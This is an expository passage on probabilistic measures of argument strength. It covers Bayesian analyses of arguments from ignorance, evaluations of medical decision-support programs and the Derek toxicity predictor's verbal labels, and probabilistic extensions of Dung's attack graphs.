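The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford applied Bayes' rule to arguments in ordinary language. Their paper *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006) distinguishes how convinced someone should be after hearing an argument from how much the argument should change their mind. "God exists, because God exists" is logically valid but changes nobody's degree of belief, so it is as weak as an argument can be.

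Their main example is the argument from ignorance, which textbooks treat as a fallacy: a drug is safe because nobody has found that it is toxic. Let h be the initial probability that the drug is toxic, n the probability that a test detects toxicity in a toxic drug, and l the probability that a harmless drug passes. Then

P(toxic | effect found) = nh / [nh + (1 − l)(1 − h)] and

P(not toxic | no effect found) = l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h].

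Suppose the prior probability that a drug is toxic (h) is 0.5, the probability that a test shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic (n) is 0.7, and the probability that it shows none if the drug is not toxic (l) is 0.9. A toxic effect then gives a probability of 0.875 that the drug is toxic, and the absence of one gives a probability of 0.75 that it is not. The second inference, an argument from ignorance, is weaker here but still reasonable. It would be worthless if the test could not detect toxicity. Two arguments of the same form can differ greatly in strength, which an account based on logical form alone cannot explain.

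In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) found that people were more convinced by 50 tests than by one. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) varied the reliability of the source instead. They gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on four topics, such as whether privatizing public transport is beneficial. Each dialogue came in eight versions, which combined a positive or negative claim, a reliable or unreliable source, and a listener whose existing belief in the view was stronger or weaker. The participants read all the versions and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be.

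| What varied | Higher average | Lower average |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 5.58 (reliable) | 3.21 (unreliable) |
| Claim | 4.53 (positive) | 4.27 (negative) |
| Listener's earlier belief | 4.47 (stronger) | 4.32 (weaker) |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction Hahn and colleagues expected. But only the source had a large effect, and almost any theory of argument would predict that people trust a research body more than passers-by in a television interview. The experiment did not measure the participants' own probabilities, so it could not show whether the ratings changed by the amounts Bayes' rule requires.

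A second experiment, with 72 students, tested arguments that something is true because nobody has denied it. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a colleague who has not said that he will miss the staff picnic. This means little if nobody has replied to the invitation and a lot if everyone has. If 90 per cent of the people who are not coming have said so, and nobody who is coming has said that they will miss it, his silence multiplies the odds that he will come by 10. The students' ratings also depended on the source of the information. They gave an average of 6.16 to the argument that a library book is on the shelf because the catalogue does not list it as absent, but only 4.0 to the argument that a book is missing because the catalogue does not list it as present. These results are better evidence for the theory, because the same form of argument was weak for some topics and fairly strong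 for others.

Critics had objected that people cannot supply exact probabilities. Hahn and Oaksford reply that five values, from "very unlikely" at 0.1 to "almost certain" at 0.9, may be precise enough for a given purpose. The experiment with rounded certainty factors in MYCIN gives this some support. A rough scale still requires a starting probability, though. Two people whose starting probabilities differ widely can agree on the strength of an argument and still disagree about its conclusion.

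### Arguments from conditional probabilities

Medical studies often report results as conditional probabilities. In one breast cancer trial, 90 per cent of patients given chemotherapy with tamoxifen survived free of disease, against 85 per cent of those given tamoxifen alone. Hunter and Potyka (2023), in *Syntactic reasoning with conditional probabilities in deductive argumentation*, build arguments directly from such statements. Each statement gives a range for a probability, and each inference rule calculates a range that is certain to contain the true value. If P(A) lies between l₁ and u₁, and P(B | A) between l₂ and u₂, then

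l₁ × l₂ ≤ P(B) ≤ min(1, u₁ × u₂ + 1 − l₁).

For the patient whose probability of having lost weight is 0.8, the logic of argumentation gave only a lower bound of 0.56. This rule adds an upper bound of 0.76.

The ranges widen quickly. Starting from a fact with probability 0.9, applying three rules of strength 0.9 in turn gives ranges of 0.81 to 0.91, 0.73 to 1, and 0.66 to 1. Knowing how likely each conclusion is when its premise is false would keep the ranges narrow, but studies often do not report this. Hunter and Potyka also know of no set of rules that can derive every valid conclusion. A program can find the narrowest possible range by solving an optimization problem, but the solution does not show the step-by-step reasoning that arguments were used to show.

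Their system keeps the probabilities a study reports separate from doubts about the study. Suppose a large independent trial finds that one treatment cures 75 per cent of patients, while a small trial sponsored by the manufacturer finds that another cures 99 per cent. A doctor can treat the poor quality of the second trial as an argument against relying on it, without deciding how far to reduce the 99 per cent.

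Suppose the labels for the elderly patient with weight loss and a normal blood test mean that 70 per cent of patients with weight loss have cancer, 50 per cent of elderly patients have it, and 40 per cent of patients with a normal test do not. A program that applies each statement to her separately gets 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 for her probability of cancer, so even the two arguments for cancer contradict each other. The doctor needs the probability for patients with all three findings, which could be anything from 0 to 1 given these statements.

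A single figure results from adding a starting probability and assuming that the findings are independent both among patients with cancer and among those without it. The table shows the likelihood ratio that each label then implies.

| Starting probability | Weight loss | Old age | Normal test | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44 | 19 | 28.5 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
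| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

If the starting probability of cancer is 0.05, all three findings are evidence for cancer, including the normal blood test that was supposed to count against it. All three are evidence against cancer if the starting probability is 0.8. Reading the labels as likelihood ratios, as Heckerman did, avoids this reversal, but a doctor still needs a starting probability to reach a diagnosis.

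## Trials and deployed systems, 1980 to 2026

The programs Fox's group built for doctors used no prior probabilities, and some of them gave every argument the same weight. In theory, such programs should sometimes make mistakes, but only tests can show how often. The group ran several tests in medicine, and the makers of a toxicity program later compared its verbal labels with laboratory results.

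### Four medical programs

The earliest test predates the logic of argumentation. In *Alternatives to Bayes?*, Fox, Barber and Bardhan (1980) wrote rules for diagnosing dyspepsia (indigestion) that closely followed the way clinicians think. They compared the rules with a successful Bayesian program for the same condition and concluded, without claiming greater accuracy, that rules might have "considerable potential as an efficient alternative".

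CAPSULE, a later program, helps general practitioners choose a drug. As Fox describes it, the program builds arguments for and against each drug from nine factors, including cost, side effects and interactions with the patient's other drugs. It then ranks the drugs by the ratio of the number of arguments for to the number against. The ratio does not depend on the total number of arguments, so a drug with two arguments for it and one against ranks the same as a drug with four for and two against.

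Walton, Gierl and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases*, tested CAPSULE with 42 general practitioners in Oxfordshire. Each doctor prescribed for 36 simulated cases based on real consultations, twelve at each of three levels of support. Two other doctors scored the prescriptions from 0 to 8 by how closely the drug, dose and duration matched the advice of five experts.

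| Support | Cases in which the doctor ignored a cheaper, equally effective drug (median) | Score (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical list of drugs | 50% | 6.0 |
| CAPSULE's ranked list | 36% | 6.8 |
| Ranked list with reasons available | 35% | 6.7 |

Fox's 2003 summary of this trial is more favourable. Fox reports that CAPSULE reduced missed cheaper drugs by 50 per cent, but the medians fell by only 28 to 30 per cent. In the pilot study the average fell from 31 to 12 per cent, or by about 60 per cent, so Fox's figure matches neither result. Fox also reports 70 per cent more agreement with the experts, while the median score rose by only about 13 per cent. These two figures may be compatible, since full agreement can rise much faster than a score that gives credit for near misses.

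The trial also did not test whether CAPSULE could produce a good list for a new patient by counting arguments. Its builders had given it 800 facts, with which it reproduced the experts' choices exactly on the trial's cases, and the scorers judged the doctors against those same choices. The results therefore show only that doctors will follow a good list.

The reasons did not seem to help either. They were one keystroke away, but 17 of the 42 doctors never looked at them, and only five of the 41 interviewed found them helpful. This counts against a method whose supporters value it partly for its explanations. However, the comparison between giving reasons and giving only the ranked list is weakened by a design mistake, because doctors saw the three sets of cases in the ratio 4:1:1 with reasons available and 1:2:3 with only the list. Walton and colleagues concluded after further analysis that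 the mistake had not biased the results.

The third program, RAGs, assesses whether a healthy woman with a family history of breast cancer is likely to carry a gene for it. Coulson, Glasspool and colleagues (2001) write in *RAGs* that few general practitioners feel confident making such assessments. Each rule in RAGs has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. One rule applies if two or more of the woman's parents, sisters or children developed breast cancer before the age of 40. The program adds the weights of the rules that apply and uses the total to classify her risk as normal, moderately raised or high.

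According to Fox, RAGs and the leading statistical software agreed on the risk class of each of 50 families. RAGs' weights can reproduce a probability calculation if each point stands for the same change in the odds, as in Henrion's ledger. With only three classes, small errors in the weights seldom change a family's class. Even if the 50 families were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a disagreement rate as high as 6 per cent.

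Emery, Walton and colleagues (2000), in *Computer support for interpreting family histories of breast and ovarian cancer*, compared RAGs with pen and paper and with Cyrillic, a program for clinical geneticists that calculates numerical risks. Thirty-six general practitioners managed six simulated cases with each method. They made a median of six appropriate decisions with RAGs and three with each of the other methods. RAGs advised the doctors on what to do, whereas Cyrillic gave them a number to interpret, so the difference is probably due more to presentation than to the underlying calculation.

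CADMIUM, the fourth program, helps radiographers decide whether abnormalities in breast X-rays are malignant. It gives all arguments equal weight. Fox reports clear improvements in the radiographers' decisions but gives no figures.

Only the dyspepsia study and the two studies of RAGs compared an argument system with a probabilistic one. The trials of CAPSULE and CADMIUM compared doctors or radiographers who had the program's advice with those without it, so a probabilistic program might have helped just as much. Cancer Research UK's *New computer software helps GPs spot family cancer risk* (2007) reports that general practitioners in East Anglia made better referrals when they used GRAIDS, a later program for assessing family risk of breast and bowel cancer. This is likewise evidence for decision support in general.

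### Why crude weights can work

The psychologist Robyn Dawes had already found that crude weights often predict well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compared three ways to predict an outcome from several measurements: human judgment, a formula that weights the measurements equally, and a formula with weights fitted to earlier cases. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

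| What was predicted | Judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of graduate students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than the judges every time, and better than the fitted weights in both groups of students. Those groups had only about a hundred members each, so the fitted weights partly reflected chance variation in the sample. The fitted weights did better than equal weights in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients, enough to estimate the weights well.

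A small calculation shows why the exact weights matter so little. Suppose two findings vary equally and the first should get three times the weight of the second. If the findings are uncorrelated, a total that weights them equally has a correlation of 0.89 with the correct total. This rises to 0.96 if the correlation between the findings is 0.5, and falls to 0.76 if it is −0.5.

The method relies on someone choosing the right findings and knowing whether each one supports or opposes a conclusion. It also assumes that this doesn't depend on the other findings. That assumption failed for the cough and hoarseness, which each suggested a tumour but together suggested an infection. A high correlation means only that the formula puts cases in roughly the right order, which is enough for ranking drugs, as CAPSULE does, but not for deciding whether to operate.

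Bayesian networks can also work with crude probabilities. In *The Sensitivity of Belief Networks to Imprecise Probabilities* (1996), Malcolm Pradhan, Max Henrion and colleagues tested networks for diagnosing liver and bile disease. Experts had graded how often each disease causes each finding, and the researchers converted these grades into probabilities in several very different ways. They also added random errors to the log odds. The largest errors typically changed the odds by a factor of ten or more, enough to turn a probability of 0.2 into 0.71 or 0.02. Yet the average probability that the networks assigned to the patient's actual disease fell only modestly.

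In a companion paper, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues offered two explanations. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when averaged over many cases, and strong evidence often pushes a probability so close to 0 or 1 that errors barely move it. In an invented example, ten independent findings each have a likelihood ratio of 3 and together raise the probability of a disease from 5 per cent to 99.97 per cent. The result does not change if an expert doubles five of the ratios and halves the other five, but it falls to 75 per cent if the expert halves all ten. The networks' robustness to random errors therefore does not protect them against a consistent bias.

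This result weakens the objection that probability requires numbers no expert can supply, but it also helps to explain why Fox's programs did well without them. MYCIN's recommended treatments had likewise hardly changed when its developers rounded the certainty factors. Since rough numbers make so little difference, those who favor arguments over probabilities need a reason other than the difficulty of estimating numbers.

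### Derek and its verbal labels

The logic of argumentation has had its longest practical use in toxicology. Derek, a program from the not-for-profit company Lhasa Limited in Leeds, predicts whether a compound is toxic by searching its chemical structure for alerts, which are fragments that experts have linked to toxicity. *The use of expert systems for toxicology risk prediction* (Parsons and McBurney, 2003) cites a test of an early version on 250 chemicals. Derek correctly identified 98 per cent of the 112 that cause mutations in the Ames test, a standard test on bacteria, and 70 per cent of those that do not. Roughly 27 per cent of its warnings were therefore false alarms.

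That version gave no arguments against toxicity. In the StAR project, Lhasa and the Imperial Cancer Research Fund built a program that gave arguments both for and against a compound causing cancer. In one example from Parsons and McBurney, a molecule contains an epoxide, a group typical of substances that cause cancer directly, and a further measurement suggests that the body would absorb it easily. There is no argument against this, so the program calls the compound a "probable human carcinogen". Another molecule has an alert associated with cancer in rats and mice, but the animals developed cancer only at high doses, which makes the inference to humans doubtful. The program reports this evidence as equivocal.

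Lhasa built the project's results into the next version, Derek for Windows. Its labels run from "certain" through "probable", "plausible", "equivocal", "doubted" and "improbable" to "impossible". A separate label, "open", means that there is no evidence either way, and users see it as "nothing to report". In the model that Philip Judson, Carol Marchant and Jonathan Vessey published in 2003, arguments follow the weakest-link rule, and the program compares the strongest argument for a conclusion with the strongest argument against it. Like the possibilistic systems, Derek therefore does not count arguments, which suits chemistry because two alerts may describe overlapping parts of one molecule.

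### How often each label was right

Judson, Stalford and Vessey (2012) compared Derek's labels with laboratory results in seven datasets, which covered mutations in bacteria, chromosome damage, cancer and skin allergies. The last column of the table, calculated by Bayes' rule, shows the share of compounds with each label that would be active, or toxic, if only 5 per cent of all compounds tested were active and each label kept its likelihood ratio from the pooled data.

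| Label | Active | Inactive | Share active | Share active if 5% of all compounds were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 488 | 14 | 97% | 65% |
| Plausible | 6,873 | 1,930 | 78% | 16% |
| Equivocal | 256 | 245 | 51% | 5% |
| Improbable | 2 | 16 | 11% | Under 1% |
| No alert | 2,756 | 8,081 | 25% | 2% |

The labels are in the right order, and "equivocal" compounds were active almost exactly half the time. The study is better evidence for verbal labels than the medical trials are, because it tests the labels themselves on thousands of compounds. However, Derek's developers ran the study and describe it as an illustration of their method, not a full evaluation.

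The figures at the two ends of the scale are the least informative. Only 18 compounds were rated "improbable" and one "doubted". The 97 per cent for "probable" mostly measures how well one experiment predicts another, because Derek usually assigns that label when its database already shows the compound to be active in another species or strain. For example, if the user asks about mammals and the database has a positive result in mice, Derek answers "probable".

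Results also differed between kinds of toxicity, which the pooled figures do not show. Two datasets on bacterial mutations supplied 72 per cent of the compounds. In the cancer data, 68 per cent of "plausible" compounds were active, and in the data on chromosome damage, 64 per cent of "equivocal" ones were. Among compounds without an alert, the share that proved active ranged from 11 per cent in one set of skin tests to 34 per cent for chromosome damage.

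The last column differs so much from the one before it because about half the compounds in the study were active. The label "plausible" multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 3.5, but in a group where few compounds are toxic, most of those with this label would still be harmless. "Equivocal" leaves the odds almost unchanged in any group, so it means a 50 per cent chance of toxicity only where half the compounds are toxic.

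Judson and colleagues proposed a score called veracity to sum up how well a program's labels perform. They assumed that the seven labels should be evenly spaced, so that 83 per cent of "probable" compounds are active, 67 per cent of "plausible" ones, 50 per cent of "equivocal" ones, and so on. With R for the ideal share, n for the number of compounds with a label and a for the number of those that are active, the score is

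veracity = 1 − (sum of |Rn − a| over all labels) / (total number of labelled compounds).

Derek's veracity scores on the seven datasets ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. Veracity measures calibration, so a program scores lower if its "probable" predictions are right 97 per cent of the time instead of 83. A program that called every compound "equivocal" would score a perfect 1 on any dataset in which half the compounds were active, although its labels would not separate toxic compounds from harmless ones. Veracity must therefore be read alongside a measure of how well the labels separate the two.

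Users often read Derek's "nothing to report" as a prediction that a compound is safe, although it means only that Derek has no argument. Judson and colleagues found that the data would justify a rule that mutagenicity is "doubted" when no alert applies, provided Derek's knowledge covers that kind of compound. Later versions compare compounds that have no mutagenicity alert with a library of tested substances and flag any fragments missing from it.

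### From labels to regulatory decisions

Drug makers use Derek to assess impurities that might damage DNA. When an impurity has no test results, the international guideline ICH M7 recommends consulting two complementary programs, one based on expert rules and one on statistics. Foster, Fowkes and colleagues (2020), in *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*, pair Derek with Lhasa's statistical program, Sarah. They treat any Derek label from "equivocal" upwards as positive, so the distinctions between those labels are lost at this stage. In the three mutagenicity datasets of Judson and colleagues, counting "equivocal" as positive would catch 158 more active compounds and raise 184 more false alarms. This is reasonable if missing a mutagen is worse than running an unnecessary test.

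The arguments become useful again when an expert reviews the prediction. In one of Foster and colleagues' cases, Derek labelled a compound "equivocal" because it contains a group that can release formaldehyde, which reacts with DNA. Sarah predicted no mutations with 58 per cent confidence, a score that corresponds to about 75 per cent accuracy. But none of the examples behind Sarah's prediction contained that group, so the reviewers set the prediction aside, in effect undercutting its argument, and the compound proved mutagenic. In another case, the reviewers overruled Derek's warning because two closely related compounds were known to be harmless, and the laboratory result again agreed with them.

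Foster and colleagues report results for 17 compounds that workshop organizers had chosen for their difficulty. Used alone, Derek classified eight correctly and Sarah six. Counting a compound as positive if either program did gave five correct answers, whereas the expert reviewers got eleven right. The reviewers worked for Lhasa and the sample is tiny, so the figures are weak evidence of how much review usually helps. They do show why a regulator would want to see the reasons for a prediction as well as its label.

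Scientists were still using Derek in this way in 2026. Pietrzak, Dąbrówka and colleagues (2026), in *Biotransformation of common NSAIDs by Cunninghamella species and resulting metabolite toxicity*, studied what happens when fungi break down common painkillers. Derek rated bacterial mutations "plausible" for two breakdown products of diclofenac, but the researchers' tests found no mutations. The tests used mixtures, whereas Derek assessed each product separately, so the results do not refute the warning. The researchers note that under ICH M7 a predicted mutagen must go through the bacterial test and then expert review. The label determines the next step without anyone having to convert it into a probability.

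Some users of Derek assign percentage bands to its labels. Georgieva, Sharkov and colleagues (2026) did this when they used Derek to check possible drugs for Parkinson's disease in *Evaluation of Pyrrole Heterocyclic Derivatives as Selective MAO-B Inhibitors and Neuroprotectors*.

| Label | Georgieva and colleagues' band | Share active in the pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 70% or more | 97% |
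| Plausible | 30–69% | 78% |
| Equivocal | Below 30% | 51% |

The bands for "plausible" and "equivocal" are both too low for the pooled data. The "equivocal" band also changes the meaning of the word. In Derek, the word means that the arguments leave a compound's toxicity unclear, but a compound with less than a 30 per cent chance of being toxic is probably safe. Raising the bands would not solve the problem, because "plausible" would mean about 16 per cent in a group of compounds where only 5 per cent are toxic. Derek's labels describe the balance of the arguments, so a chemist who wants a percentage also needs to know how common toxicity is among the compounds being tested.

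## Attack graphs with probabilities, 1995 to 2026

Derek settles a conflict by comparing the strongest argument on each side. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a method that needs no labels, only a list of arguments and a record of which attack which. Researchers later added probabilities to these attack graphs, but they gave the probability of an argument two incompatible meanings.

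### Acceptance without content

Rienstra (2012), in *Towards a probabilistic Dung-style argumentation system*, divides Dung's method into three steps. A program builds arguments and attacks from a database, selects arguments that it can accept together, and then collects their conclusions. The second step ignores the content of the arguments, so the same procedure works with many logics.

An experiment by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, which Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, describe, used this example:

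- A: Louis applied the brake and it was not faulty, so the car slowed down.
- B: The brake fluid was empty, so the brake was faulty.
- C: The car had just had a service, so the brake fluid was not empty.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. The most cautious set of acceptable arguments is the grounded extension. To find it, the program starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds every argument that these defend, and repeats this until the set stops growing. If F(S) stands for all the arguments that S defends, then

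F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C} and F({A, C}) = {A, C}.

The program accepts A and C and rejects B. The grounded extension includes A just as fully as if nobody had mentioned the brake fluid. Rahwan's participants reacted similarly, but their confidence in A did not fully recover. It fell when they read B and rose again when they read C, but stayed well below its original level.

In the patient's case, the blood test and each of the two arguments for cancer attack each other. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defined preferred extensions, which are the largest sets that contain no internal attacks and defend all their members. This case has two, one with both arguments for cancer and one with only the blood test. A sceptical program accepts neither conclusion because it requires support from every preferred extension, while a credulous program accepts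 both because it requires support from only one.

ASPIC+, a general system for building attack graphs from rules, can use strengths to break the deadlock. Prakken's *Rethinking the Rationality Postulates for Argumentation-Based Inference* explains that a rebutting argument defeats its target only if it is not weaker than the target. The blood test, at 0.4, is too weak to defeat either argument for cancer, so the program accepts both. But it uses the labels only to remove attacks, and its verdict has no degree of confidence.

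### Pollock's degrees of justification

Pollock tests such definitions on awkward examples in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001). In one, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, and people generally tell the truth. But Robert becomes unreliable around pink elephants, so believing his report gives us a reason not to believe it. Some programs look for a stable extension, which is a set of arguments that do not attack each other but together attack every argument outside the set. No such set exists here, so these programs cannot separate good arguments from bad ones, even on unrelated subjects. The grounded extension leaves the elephant's colour undecided without affecting conclusions about other subjects.

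John Pollock, a philosopher who had distinguished rebutting from undercutting in 1970, built a reasoning program called OSCAR. He thought arguments differ in strength but denied that their strengths behave like probabilities. His main objection concerned conclusions that rest on many premises. An engineer may calculate the size of a girder from 100 independent measurements. If each has a 0.99 probability of being correct, the probability that all are correct is only 0.37, yet engineers rely on such calculations without hesitation. Pollock therefore adopted the weakest-link rule, which gives the conclusion a strength of 0.99.

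The example is less persuasive than it seems. If an error in any one measurement could make the girder unsafe, a careful engineer would measure again or add a safety margin, because there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one measurement is wrong. If small errors do not matter, the girder can be safe even when some measurements are wrong, so the probability that it is safe may be far above 0.37.

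Verheij's *Arguments and Their Strength* discusses another of Pollock's objections. Probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so it seems to imply that people were justified in believing Fermat's Last Theorem centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it. Verheij replies that probability is a standard for ideal reasoning, which actual reasoners met only when Wiles found the proof. This defends the standard, but a program without a proof still needs a way to decide how much to trust a conjecture.

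Verheij also criticizes the weakest-link rule for ignoring how claims are related, as Horvitz and colleagues had criticized the fuzzy rule for "and".

Pollock also denied that a second argument for a claim automatically makes it stronger. Suppose Brown and Smith both report that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated. Two reports are better than one if people in that community speak independently, but worse if people there confirm each other's statements only when they are making things up. The strength of the joint report therefore can't be calculated from the two individual strengths without a separate fact about the community. A Bayesian would agree, but Pollock concluded that without such a fact, a claim should be only as strong as its best argument, as in possibilistic logic.

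Pollock once held that an objection weaker than its target has no effect, as in the possibilistic program P-DeLP. By 2001 he thought that such an objection reduces the strength of the conclusion. He assumed that a strength x stays the same without an objection, that it drops to 0 if the objection is at least as strong, and that raising both strengths by the same amount doesn't change the result. These assumptions imply that a weaker objection of strength y reduces x to x − y. For the patient, cancer has strength 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the argument from age adds nothing.

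Whether subtraction is correct depends on the scale. It is correct for the logarithms in Henrion's ledger if the findings are independent. But unlike Pollock's rule, the ledger also adds up the entries in favour of a claim.

### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox in 1961. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. If it is reasonable to accept any highly probable claim, it is reasonable to accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which we know to be false.

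Pollock argues that nobody is justified in believing that a particular ticket will lose. If the other 999,999 tickets lose, ticket 1 must win. By the weakest-link rule, this argument that ticket 1 will win is as strong as the argument that it will lose, so the two defeat each other, and the same happens for every ticket. The stalemate arises because the rule bases the strength of the argument that ticket 1 will win on the probability 0.999999, although its chance of winning is one in a million.

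Kyburg instead kept the separate beliefs and gave up the principle that one may always combine them, and Verheij does the same. Prakken sees problems with both answers. Pollock's answer would rule out many beliefs that seem reasonable, for instance that a particular part of a complex machine will not fail, given that some part eventually will. Kyburg's seems too strict if it makes combining beliefs irrational in general, since people do so all the time. Prakken modifies ASPIC+ so that a deduction from two or more fallible premises can be weaker than each of them. The program can then accept that any given ticket will lose and that exactly one will win, while rejecting the argument that ticket 1 will win.

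Pollock used unfair lotteries to support his view that weak objections reduce justification. Suppose ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and the other tickets share the rest equally. If there are nine others, each loses with probability 0.889, so the argument that they all lose and ticket 1 wins is fairly weak. If there are 9,999 others, each loses with probability 0.9999, so the same argument is much stronger. (Pollock uses 0.999989 instead of 0.9999, but the chances of winning would then sum to only 0.11.) He thinks the belief that ticket 1 will lose is less justified in the larger lottery. Yet ticket 1 loses with probability 0.999999 in both lotteries, so anyone betting that it will lose should want the same odds in both, and degrees of justification that differ between them would be a poor guide to betting.

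### The chance that an argument is present

Li, Oren and Norman, in *Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks*, which they presented in 2011, gave each argument and each attack a probability of being present in the graph. Each combination of arguments and attacks that could be present forms an ordinary attack graph. Researchers call this the constellation approach. If the arguments are independent and the attacks certain, the probability of a graph is

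the product of P(a) for every argument a that is present × the product of 1 − P(a) for every argument a that is absent.

The program finds the grounded extension of each graph. The probability of accepting an argument is the total probability of the graphs whose grounded extension contains it.

In their example, a speaker is deciding whether to use argument a in a discussion. The probability that the other participants know argument c is 0.7, and the probability that they know argument d is 0.3. Argument a attacks c, and d attacks a.

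| What the others know | Probability | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Neither c nor d | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | a |
| Only c | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | a |
| Only d | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | d |
| Both | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | c and d |

Argument a survives with probability 0.21 + 0.49 = 0.70. Argument c is known with probability 0.7 but survives with probability only 0.21, because it survives only when d defeats a.

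Attacks can be uncertain too. In an example from Polberg and Hunter, argument A attacks argument B, but there is a probability of 0.81 that both arguments are present without the attack, as might happen if a listener does not notice the conflict. The listener then accepts A with probability 0.91 and B with probability 0.90.

### Belief in an argument

Matthias Thimm and Anthony Hunter developed an alternative, the epistemic approach, which keeps the graph fixed and treats each argument's probability as a person's degree of belief in it. Polberg and Hunter suggest that this can mean how strongly the person believes the premises and the conclusion drawn from them. The person believes the argument if the value is above 0.5 and disbelieves it if the value is below 0.5.

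Several conditions, which a user can adopt or reject separately, restrict how beliefs may fit together. The coherence condition is that if A attacks B, then

P(A) ≤ 1 − P(B).

Suppose that argument A attacks argument B, and that A is assigned 0.6 and B is assigned 0.9. In the constellation approach, the program accepts B only if B is present and A is absent, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. In the epistemic approach, the numbers are incoherent because their sum, 1.5, exceeds 1, so the person who holds these beliefs must lower at least one of them. A more lenient condition allows belief in both arguments if B has the higher number, as it does here.

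The two approaches disagree because the constellation approach treats 0.9 as an input set before taking the attack into account, while the epistemic approach treats it as the person's belief after considering everything. The constellation approach's results, 0.6 for A and 0.36 for B, are themselves coherent. Its results are always coherent when the attack is certain, because the grounded extension never contains both an argument and its target.

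If belief in A is 0.6, coherence alone allows any belief in B from 0 to 0.4. Another condition requires belief in an attacked argument to be at least 1 minus the total belief in its attackers, which here is also 0.4. Together, the two conditions fix belief in B at 0.4, whatever the person initially thought of B.

Coherence is a reasonable condition when two arguments cannot both be right, but it needs to be applied carefully when one argument undercuts another. A doctor may be 90 per cent sure that her patient was dieting but still 70 per cent sure, because of other evidence, that the patient has cancer. Coherence can limit her belief in the argument from weight loss, but it should not limit her belief that the patient has cancer.

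### Which event has the probability?

The probability of an argument is undefined until someone specifies an event, because an argument, unlike a claim, is not true or false. Rienstra suggests that the event could be that the evidence behind the argument is true, or that an opponent knows the argument. Neither fits the patient's labels, because her doctor is certain of the facts and knows all three arguments, so both probabilities would be 1. The labels could still be the chances that the arguments hold for this patient, as they are in the theory of belief functions.

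With this meaning, the constellation approach gives the following results. The last two columns show what sceptical and credulous programs accept.

| Arguments that are present | Probability | Sceptical | Credulous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or both for cancer, no blood test | 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51 | Cancer | Cancer |
| Only the blood test | 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 | No cancer | No cancer |
| The blood test and one or both for cancer | 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34 | Neither | Both |
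| None | 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 | Neither | Neither |

The sceptical program accepts cancer with probability 0.51 and its absence with probability 0.06. These match the belief-function results before Dempster's rule removes the conflict. Rienstra loosely interprets the sceptical and credulous probabilities as lower and upper bounds, which gives 0.51 to 0.85 for cancer and 0.06 to 0.40 for its absence. The upper bounds equal the totals that the logic of argumentation gave separately for each side.

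Whether to remove the conflict depends on what the labels measure. If they measured whether people in a discussion know the arguments, the 0.34 should stay, because people can know arguments that contradict each other. But if an argument that holds guarantees its conclusion, as with belief functions, the conflicting cases are impossible, and removing them gives the earlier support of 0.77 for cancer.

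The epistemic approach yields no conclusion from these labels. The 0.7 for weight loss and the 0.4 for the blood test sum to 1.1, which violates the coherence condition. The doctor must lower one of them, but the condition does not determine which.

### Shared premises and the number of graphs

Li and colleagues call independence a "critical simplifying assumption". It fails when arguments share premises, so Rienstra attaches probabilities to rules instead of arguments. In one example, a car has room for only three of four friends. Anne certainly wants to come, while Bob, Chris and David want to with probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. An argument that there is no room for Anne requires all three of the others to want to come, which has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. The argument that Bob can come requires only that Bob wants to, so it is present whenever the first argument is. Both are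 therefore present with probability 0.21, but treating them as independent would give 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105.

Independence remained a common assumption long afterwards. *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (2024) defines its graphs for any probability distribution but assumes independence for most of its analysis.

Even with independence, the calculation grows quickly, because each uncertain argument can double the number of graphs. Li and colleagues therefore also estimated the result by sampling graphs at random. For an error of at most ε with 95 per cent confidence, the number of samples must exceed

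4p(1 − p)/ε² − 4,

where p is the estimated probability. An estimate near the patient's 0.51 with an error of at most 0.01 needs about 10,000 samples, however many arguments there are. In tests on graphs with up to 16 arguments, sampling became faster than the exact calculation at about 13 arguments for an error of 0.01 and about 15 for an error of 0.005.

Fazzinga, Flesca and Parisi, in *Efficiently Estimating the Probability of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, compared how hard it is to calculate exact probabilities for different kinds of extension. A program can efficiently calculate the probability that a given set is a stable extension. Calculating the probability that the set is the grounded extension is as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula, although finding the grounded extension of a single graph is easy.

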